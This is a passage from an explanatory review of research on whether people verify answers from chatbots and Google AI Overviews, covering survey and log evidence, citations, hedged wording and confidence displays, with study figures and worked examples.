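Some of this gap exists because the two figures cover different situations. People who get news from chatbots are unusually interested in news, and many use a chatbot to learn more about a story, while the panel covered every kind of Google search. Google also turns Overviews off for some searches about breaking news, when readers might most want to see the original report.

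The survey also counts people, while the logs count answers. Suppose four of ten users ask five questions each and open a source every time, while the other six ask 80 questions each and never open one. In a survey, 40% would truthfully say that they always click through, but the logs would show clicks on only 20 of 500 answers, or 4%. Heavy users may plausibly check less, though neither the survey nor the logs test this. If they do, the two results could differ tenfold even if everyone remembered their habits correctly.

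The Reuters Institute warns, however, that respondents may not recall what they did, or may give the answer that sounds best. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the first concern. Hardly any participants could say with confidence that their search pages had changed, even though Overviews had disappeared from about four in ten of their searches for two weeks. People who don't notice whether an Overview is there are unlikely to know how often they click its links. The pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared in the simulator were similarly mistaken about what they had checked.

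Dabran-Zivan and colleagues observed 30 people searching Google and then interviewed them. Twenty-six said that an author's expertise mattered when they judged a web page, but during the search only four visibly paid attention to who the author was, and just one looked for more information about the author. Forgetting can't explain much of this gap, because the interview came straight after the task. More likely, people described how they think a page should be judged. Still, the researchers could have missed someone who silently read the author's name.

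Comparing sources showed no such gap. All 30 participants said it was important, and all of them compared several sources on Google, though being observed may have prompted both the opinion and the behaviour.

Logs miss some real checks. For example, people can confirm an AI Overview without clicking by glancing at the extracts in the ordinary results. Many can also compare an answer with what they already know about the subject. When 30 participants used Bing-Chat, 27 judged its answers partly by whether they seemed plausible or fitted what they knew, which is a weak test for novices but sometimes a good one for experts.

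People may also be thinking of different occasions from the ones that make up most of the logs. Someone who checks every answer about their medication and none about film stars might reasonably say they often check, because they remember the medical questions. If they ask 50 questions about film stars for each one about medicine, a log would show them checking about 2% of the time.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record people's clicks, ask the same people how often they checked the answers, and find out which of the unchecked answers were wrong. The last step is the hardest outside a laboratory.

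## Do citations make people check?

People rarely open the pages that Google's AI answers cite, but a citation can still affect readers who never click it. A number or link after a sentence suggests that the claim has backing, and readers may trust it more for that reason alone, whether it is right or wrong. A citation also makes it easier to reach a page that might expose a mistake. This can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they open the page and it deals with the claim.

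### Trust in answers with links

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 participants each asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, ten questions of their own. Participants saw up to three sentences of each reply, with zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, found by searching Google for the text of the reply, while others got addresses picked at random from those for other people's questions.

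Trust averaged 7.73 for replies without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust, but four more made no clear difference.

Ding and colleagues write that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The one direct comparison included only random citations that participants had looked at, and it found no clear difference from having none (7.55 compared with 7.73). The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

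Participants hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the replies that had citations, and they trusted those replies less. They may have looked because they already doubted the reply, or seeing the source's address may have lowered their trust. The experiment can't show which, because participants chose when to look. Those who saw a random address didn't trust the next few replies any less, perhaps because an address alone seldom proves that a source is irrelevant.

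Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024 and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 4,927 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read nine answers that Google's AI had written, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point trust scale that combined five questions. Groups saw the same text in different forms. The table shows how trust in each form compared with trust in a plain AI answer without links.

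| Version of the answer | Trust (points) | Willingness to share it (points) | Time per answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 |
| With colours that marked uncertain text | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 |

Links raised the average trust rating by only about one-eleventh of a point. Li and Aral also conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but that difference is even smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they tested it by reshuffling the groups (p = 0.27). People were also less willing to share AI answers, and that difference remained significant in the same test.

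To test whether bad links also raise trust, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken link or one to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that even invalid or invented links create trust. However, the other links in those answers still worked, so someone who opened a link could easily have landed on a good page.

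Google's AI made a more telling error by itself. Asked how governments fight inflation, it included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article whose title made clear it was about deflation. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly raised trust, so people trusted the answer more because of a link that could have exposed its mistake. This result comes from one of nine answers, so it needs replication.

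The coloured answers had green marks on text that matched other pages and orange marks on text that conflicted with them. Some had both colours and others only orange, and the orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower for trust than those with both. If each version covered about half of the answers, orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and the two colours together barely changed it, although Li and Aral describe both versions as lowering trust. People also spent less time on coloured answers. These answers had no links, so readers who doubted a sentence because it was marked orange had no source to open.

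### What people do with the links

Neither experiment shows whether links help people reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the first, conducted in June 2024, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could open ChatGPT's sources but not search for themselves. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

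Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Over both rounds they checked sources 30 times, and in most of those cases ChatGPT was right, so there was no error to catch. In the roughly eleven cases where it was wrong, participants who checked gave the right answer seven times and still agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer four times. One participant had accepted ChatGPT's count of the grains of rice on the last square of a Go board, then opened a source and saw that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

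The second study, in August 2024, was a controlled experiment with 308 Americans. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Again, participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

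| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Discernment (agreement with right answers minus agreement with wrong ones) starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which raised discernment by about 16 points when Theta gave no explanation and about 8 points when it did. The smaller gain is more relevant to chatbots, which nearly always explain their answers.

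Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but they also made those answers seem better justified. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, adding links raised the rating for how well it was justified from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answers to those questions rose from 4.9 to 5.4. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have wrongly concluded that links made people more gullible.

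Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% when the answer came without links. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

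Even so, nearly two-thirds of the people who opened a source stayed with the wrong answer. They spent about a minute longer on the question than those who didn't click. The pages were real and mostly accurate, but opening one often didn't reveal the error. This may be partly because the researchers found the pages by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct. A page found that way may not be the best one for exposing the mistake.

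In their comments, 29 participants said they had rejected an answer from Theta because it had no sources. Theta included links equally often with right and wrong answers, so this rule would have led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. It may help explain why agreement with right answers was lowest when Theta gave only the answer.

### Why contradictions helped

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

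A contradiction like this is easy to check. Both numbers are on the screen, so the reader only has to compare them, much as people in the maze experiments could follow an explanation without solving the maze. Checking a link takes more work, since the reader has to leave the answer, find the right passage on another page and compare the two. In the think-aloud study, people who noticed a contradiction often asked further questions until they had resolved it.

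The comparison isn't randomised, because the contradictions occurred in the answers to three specific questions, and people may have found those wrong answers less plausible for other reasons. Even when an answer's own explanation disproved it, people still accepted the answer seven times out of ten.

### Hover cards, lists and sidebars

A better layout might help if the effort of opening a source is part of the problem. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, compared the July 2025 versions of nine chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All nine put references in the text, and most also listed them in a sidebar or below the answer. Twelve undergraduates used every system and judged how accurate its answers were. Hovering and clicking rates stayed below 25% on all nine. ChatGPT had the highest,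 at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

The students had been told to judge accuracy, so their rates are probably higher than those of people at home. Being watched may matter too. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, people opened sources 64% of the time while thinking aloud in front of a researcher, but only 26% of the time in the online experiment. The comparison also can't show that ChatGPT's layout made people click more, because ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek only 2.1, and more links give people more chances to click.

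*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) avoided this problem by giving all 372 participants the same chatbot, built on a Perplexity model, and changing only how it displayed its sources. Participants used it to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Every version had clickable numbers in the text. Depending on the version, each source's other details, including its title and an extract, appeared in a list the reader had to open, on a card that popped up under the cursor, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the matching sentence.

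| Display | Times a source card was hovered over | Sources opened | Total reading time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Pop-up card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

These are averages per person over the whole session, in which the chatbot showed about 26 citations. People with the closed list opened almost four times as many sources as people with pop-up cards. He and Liu suggest that deliberately opening something commits people to reading it. A simpler explanation is that, with the closed list, clicking a number was a quick way to find out what the source was, whereas a pop-up card already showed this. More clicks may therefore mean only that a page shows less without a click.

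The pop-up card's title and extract are enough for a reader who wants to tell a government report from a blog, but often not for one who wants to find out whether the report supports a particular sentence. The hover counts for the sidebar and the list below the answer are hard to interpret because their cards were always on the screen, so the cursor could pass over them by accident.

The layouts clearly changed what people did, but made no significant difference to how much they trusted the chatbot. All four layouts showed sources, so the experiment didn't compare showing sources with showing none. Participants also had to cite at least four sources in their essays, so many may have opened pages to find something to cite rather than to check what the chatbot had told them.

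### How often the cited page supports the claim

Opening a source is more useful if the page supports true claims but not false ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, May 2026) found that 11% of individual factual claims in the overviews were unsupported by their citations. The magazine *Popular Science* incorrectly reported this figure as a share of results.

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending searches to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims, each stating one fact. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages its Overview cited. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of its verdicts.

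| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages support the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The pages disagree with each other about it | 1.4% |
| The pages contradict it | 2.7% |
| None of the pages mentions it | 7.0% |

The 11% combines the last three verdicts. For example, one Overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flight around it that did not enter orbit.

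The average Overview contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 lacked support. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, nearly four in five Overviews would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse Overviews, so the true share is likely lower, but it could still be far above the 11% that Popular Science reported.

The 11% may be too high because Xu and colleagues didn't collect posts or videos from social media, where some of the claims that no page seemed to mention may have had support. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone made up about 13% of the citations. The figure may also understate the problem for readers, because a claim passed if any page cited in the Overview backed it. Someone who opens only the link beside a claim could find no support there, even though a different link confirms it.

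In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much weaker support in September 2026. They gave Google 3,611 health questions from a collection designed to test AI systems and used a classifier to compare statements in the Overviews with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier being stricter than people, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could test (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

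That leaves about 43% of tested statements without support, compared with 11% of claims in the May study. Agnoli and colleagues point to harder questions and different software. Difficulty probably explains only a little of the gap, because the classifier's own support rate fell only from 52% for the simplest health questions to 46% for the most complex. The number of claims in each tested item may matter more. If a statement contains three claims and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, at least one will lack support about 30% of the time. Health may also be harder for Google's AI than sport, which accounted for half of the trending searches.

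Neither figure is the share of false statements, because a cited page can omit a true claim or support a false one. In the health study, Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on criteria written by physicians, and those that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). This suggests that the presence of citations is a poor sign of a good answer. But most of the lost points were for missing advice, not errors, so the scores are a weak test of whether unsupported statements tend to be false. Amani and colleagues did find that unsupported claims in chatbot answers were less accurate.

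Poor citations make each check less informative. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and that the cited pages support 60% of the right claims and 30% of the wrong ones. A reader who opens every link will find no support for 36 right claims and 7 wrong ones. An unsupported claim then has a 16% chance of being wrong, not much higher than the 10% chance before checking. If the pages supported 95% of the right claims instead, only 4.5 right claims would lack support, and an unsupported claim would have a 61% chance of being wrong. With the poorer citations, a reader who opens a few links and keeps finding no support may reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time.

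Citations can also be missing where a mistake would do the most harm. For health questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, 17.6% of the Overviews cited nothing, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. The difference was smaller for short questions, which are closer to what people usually type into Google.

### More trust and a little more checking

Citations change both trust and checking, but mostly in different people. In Li and Aral's experiment, links increased the time people spent on an answer by about 6 seconds. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links added 11 seconds for right answers without explanations and 30 seconds for wrong ones, but 61% of participants never opened a link. For them, apart from what the web address revealed, a citation was only a sign that the answer had backing. The minority who opened links probably account for much of the improvement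 in discernment.

The trust experiments used answers from early 2024, when links were less common in chatbots. People who now see links on most answers may notice them less, or may have learned to distrust answers without them. The experiment by He and Liu doesn't settle this, because it had no version without links.

It is also unclear whether links increase checking overall. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to run their own searches, so a link could only add to the checking they did. At home, people may open a link instead of searching for an independent page. Yazan and colleagues let participants choose which pages to open, and few of those pages were linked by the chatbot. But everyone in that experiment had links, so there was no group without them for comparison. To find out how much checking links add or replace, researchers would have to remove the links for some participants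 and leave everyone free to search.

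## Do hedged answers make people check?

Readers can check an answer by following its link, and a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives them a reason to do so. In the traveller example, checking only the hedged answers saved time because the hedges appeared on most wrong answers and few right ones. Real chatbots may hedge less accurately, and readers may reject a hedged answer instead of checking it.

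Wording can make people less willing to rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an experiment with trivia questions, people chose between using a language model's answer and looking the answer up. They relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". But choosing to look something up takes less effort than doing it, so these results may overstate how often hedging makes people check.

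### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied what people do when they are free to check an AI's answers. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three were also shown AI answers with links, presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written these answers, and half were wrong.

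One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so participants couldn't tell from a hedge whether an answer was wrong.

| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
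|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the system's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the system's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Said they ran their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges reduced agreement and confidence and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same directions, but those changes could be due to chance. This is weak evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the perspective of a hedge matters, because the two hedged groups didn't clearly differ from each other on these measures. Agreement fell more within the impersonal group, from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones, than within the first-person group,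 where it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%. The two groups clearly differed only in their willingness to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid first-person hedges like "I'm not sure".

Hedges prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people said they ran their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But hedges didn't make them open the links more often. A typical participant opened a link for an estimated 9.9% of hedged answers and 14.3% of unhedged ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

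The figures for searching are self-reported and may not be reliable. Participants opened links in about a third of tasks, but in about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it.

### Wrong answers avoided and right ones lost

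An exploratory analysis separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. Every question had only two possible answers, so the published accuracy figures also show how often people accepted the system's answer.

| Group and type of answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
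| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

First-person hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and of right answers by 3. Impersonal hedges lowered them by about 15 and 12 points. That trade-off is worthwhile when half the answers are wrong, but would be a bad one with a more accurate system. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people reacted the same way, an impersonal hedge on every answer would lead them to accept about 8 fewer wrong answers and about 111 fewer right ones.

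Although the hedges were placed at random, they improved discernment, probably because they prompted people to look for other evidence, which helped them separate right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw a first-person hedge on a wrong answer got the question right only 52.0% of the time. People without AI, nearly all of whom searched for themselves, got 64.7% of the same questions right.

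### Hedges on the wrong moves

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when a model hedges only its wrong answers. They used recordings of people solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1. Each person described a piece, and the model chose one from a set that the person couldn't see. In these recordings, the model chose the wrong piece about 64% of the time.

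The 210 British participants read these exchanges and decided after each move whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. With the model's original replies, they accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate (79.0% and 78.3%). Adding a precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57.1% and barely changed acceptance of right ones.

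Two more groups saw the descriptions with hedges added. For the first group, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew the answers. For the second, the hedges went where the model was most uncertain, based on the probabilities it gave when asked which piece the person meant. The table compares how often each group accepted moves with how often people accepted the same moves without hedges.

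| Type of move | Hedges placed by the researchers | Hedges placed by the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, with a hedge | – | 87% → 49% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

Discernment rose from 21.5 points with descriptions alone to 37.3 with the researchers' hedges, about the same as for people who could see the board (34.8). With the model's own hedges it fell to 10.0, though that drop could be due to chance. The model had hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedges were on errors. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, hedges placed at random would have fallen on errors almost as often.

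Random hedges slightly improved discernment in the medical experiment. The results may differ because those participants could look things up, while the puzzle participants judged a recording and never got a reply to their questions. A reader who can't check a hedged answer can only trust it less, which helps only if the answer is wrong.

### Why an unhedged error can look safer

Once a system hedges some of its answers, readers can take an unhedged answer as a confident one. This is reasonable if the hedges are good, as they were in the traveller example, but it is risky if readers think the hedges flag more errors than they do.

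Suppose a chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and hedges on three of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. Of the 88 unhedged answers, seven are wrong, or 8%. A reader who believes that the chatbot hedges on nine in ten of its wrong answers would think that only about 1% of the unhedged ones were wrong. With the ordinary traveller's stakes, checking an unhedged answer takes three minutes and saves 3.8 minutes on average. This reader would expect it to save only about half a minute, and so would skip checks worth making. If the chatbot never hedged, a reader who knew that 10% of its answers were wrong would check them all.

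The rise from 56% to 62% in the puzzle experiment fits this account, but it is small and could be due to chance. When the researchers placed the hedges, acceptance of unhedged errors fell from 51% to 37%. In the medical experiment, people accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often than the group that never saw a hedge. Hedges may also remind readers that the system makes mistakes, which would make them warier of every answer. Both experiments were short, and people might learn to read more into a missing hedge after months of use.

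### What models know and what readers think they know

A model often has some information about its own reliability that its wording doesn't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 participants and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

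One measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the confidence of people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The overestimate was probably larger than it would be on everyday questions, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low.

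Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, people scored 54% with the longest explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A chatbot that writes three paragraphs when one sentence would do may therefore gain unwarranted trust.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. In this subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When participants overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A good hedge can help readers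 identify doubtful answers, but readers who don't know the subject still have to find better ones.

### Whether models hedge in the right places

Those matched hedges came from the researchers' instructions, but ordinary users get the model's default wording. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions. They scored how confident each answer sounded, using a small program trained on human ratings. Most of the models matched their hedges poorly without special instructions.

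On two of the three question sets, the confidence in GPT-5-mini's wording ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 54% and 57% of the time. Telling the model to hedge when unsure raised these scores to 60% and 67%. On the third and hardest set, the score rose from 76% to 81%, perhaps because the researchers counted refusals to answer as zero confidence. Users who want useful hedges may therefore have to ask for them.

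A model could use hedges differently from people and still be useful if it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They asked each model each question repeatedly and treated agreement among its replies as a measure of confidence. They then calculated the average confidence associated with each phrase, such as "I think".

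Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average confidence for each hedging phrase to predict how confident it was when it used that phrase. Their predictions were typically off by about 11 percentage points within one set of questions, but by 26 points when they applied the averages to a different set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rose only from 8 to 12 points. A reader who learns what "probably" means in a chatbot's answers about history may therefore misjudge it in answers about medicine.

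Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across subjects, but for many this depended largely on counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the consistency of Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.39, where 1 means the same order every time. Whether a model hedged was therefore more informative than whether it used "probably" or "perhaps". However, this test measured how well a model's words matched its own confidence, not whether its answers were correct.

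A model that has the right number may still describe it in the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and had them choose a description from a fixed list, such as "very likely". The models usually chose the same words for the same numbers, but the words didn't match the numbers well, especially when describing how uncertain a prediction was. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

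The puzzle research also suggests that a model's uncertainty can fail to reflect errors caused by similar-looking options. Vague instructions made GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 much less certain, as they should. Adding pieces that looked like the right one led to many more errors but hardly changed the models' uncertainty, because the models often became confident in the wrong piece. The same problem might arise when someone asks about a drug whose name resembles another's. Newer models did not steadily improve at voicing doubt. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of instructions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.5 and 3.5% for GPT-4.1. None of these studies tested the models released in autumn 2026.

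### Whether readers agree on what a hedge means

Readers broadly agree on how much confidence different hedges express. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were least confident in answers that said "I am not sure", more confident in those that said "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that said "I am sure", whichever model had written the answer.

People agree much less on how much doubt a phrase implies. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences, then kept only those close to the average that careful raters had given for the same level of confidence. That left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had three or more. Carelessness explains part of this, since some people gave the maximum confidence score to a refusal to answer. In the trivia experiment, people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 80%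 of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages rise in steps of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain some of that gap.

Such disagreement can change who checks. If one traveller takes "I think" to mean a 5% chance of error and another takes it to mean 20%, a check is worth 2.4 minutes to the first and 9.6 to the second, so only the second should spend three minutes checking.

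People also disagree about why a system hedges. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the medical experiment, 102 thought the system couldn't answer the question well, for example because it had found conflicting information. Only five said the hedge was meant to encourage them to check. A few thought the system was trying to seem human or avoid blame, and a reader who believes that has little reason to doubt a particular answer.

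### Warnings on every answer

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, tested one with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other of two possible diagnoses. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

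The warning made no meaningful difference to the students' diagnoses, according to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a later survey that discusses the trial. The students also moved less towards ChatGPT's advice than people typically do in such experiments, so they may have trusted it too little for a warning to have much effect. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject clearly wrong advice.

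*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this trial and other research, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered. In one study in the review, measures focused on the source of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Similarly, in the automation experiments, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction didn't reduce errors.

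Some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) quotes a participant who became more confident because the AI system seemed aware of its limits. The survey had only 52 participants, and its main measure was poor. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, people gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that had one.

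A warning on every answer can't show readers which answers to check. It can help people who don't know that chatbots make mistakes, but people who already know learn nothing new from it. Hedging only some answers can help readers decide which to check, but only if the hedges are accurate enough. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones.

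If a chatbot got 5% of its answers wrong and hedged on 60% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, about 6.6% of its hedged answers would be wrong. In the earlier example, where it hedged on only 10% of right answers, the figure was 24%. For the ordinary traveller, a three-minute check of a hedged answer would now save about 3.1 minutes on average, so these hedges would be hardly more useful than a permanent notice.

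A warning can also name the kinds of question that a system tends to get wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which this information helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three tasks. Someone has to know where the model fails and update the warning when the model changes, but the model doesn't have to detect each of its own mistakes.

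## Do confidence displays make people check?

A chatbot can show its confidence through hedges in its wording or through a separate display. The display might be a label such as "high confidence" or a percentage under the answer, or colour on the parts with the lowest confidence. It can cover the whole answer, a single claim or a single word.

Developers can get the underlying figure by asking the model to state its confidence, looking up the probability it gave each word, or asking the same question several times and measuring how often the replies agree. None of these methods measures truth directly. If "big" and "large" both fit, the model may give each word a low probability even if it is sure of the fact. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, acknowledges that repeating a question doesn't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Models also tend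 to be too confident in their own answers, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) says that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

Confidence percentages are older than chatbots. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which percentages helped people adjust their trust in a decision aid, and a 2021 experiment in which percentages improved people's performance. One of the studies in Goddard's review of automation bias had a similar result.

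These results may not carry over to chatbots. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that most such research used systems that sort cases into categories, where one percentage can describe the whole output. Someone who uses such a system every day can also learn how often it is right when it shows 80% confidence. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much more doubtful than others, and the next answer may be about a different subject.

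### What "85% confident" means to readers

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence given as a label, as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in words. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

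The interview participants disagreed about what the confidence percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Another would have used the figure to decide how much research to do. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each reading is.

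How a traveller interprets the 85% can decide whether they check the answer. If it is the chance that the answer is right, the ordinary traveller's three-minute check saves 7.2 minutes on average, so it is worth making. A traveller who thinks the chatbot has already checked will skip it. If 85% is the share of the answer taken from a web page, the traveller still doesn't know how likely the answer is to be wrong.

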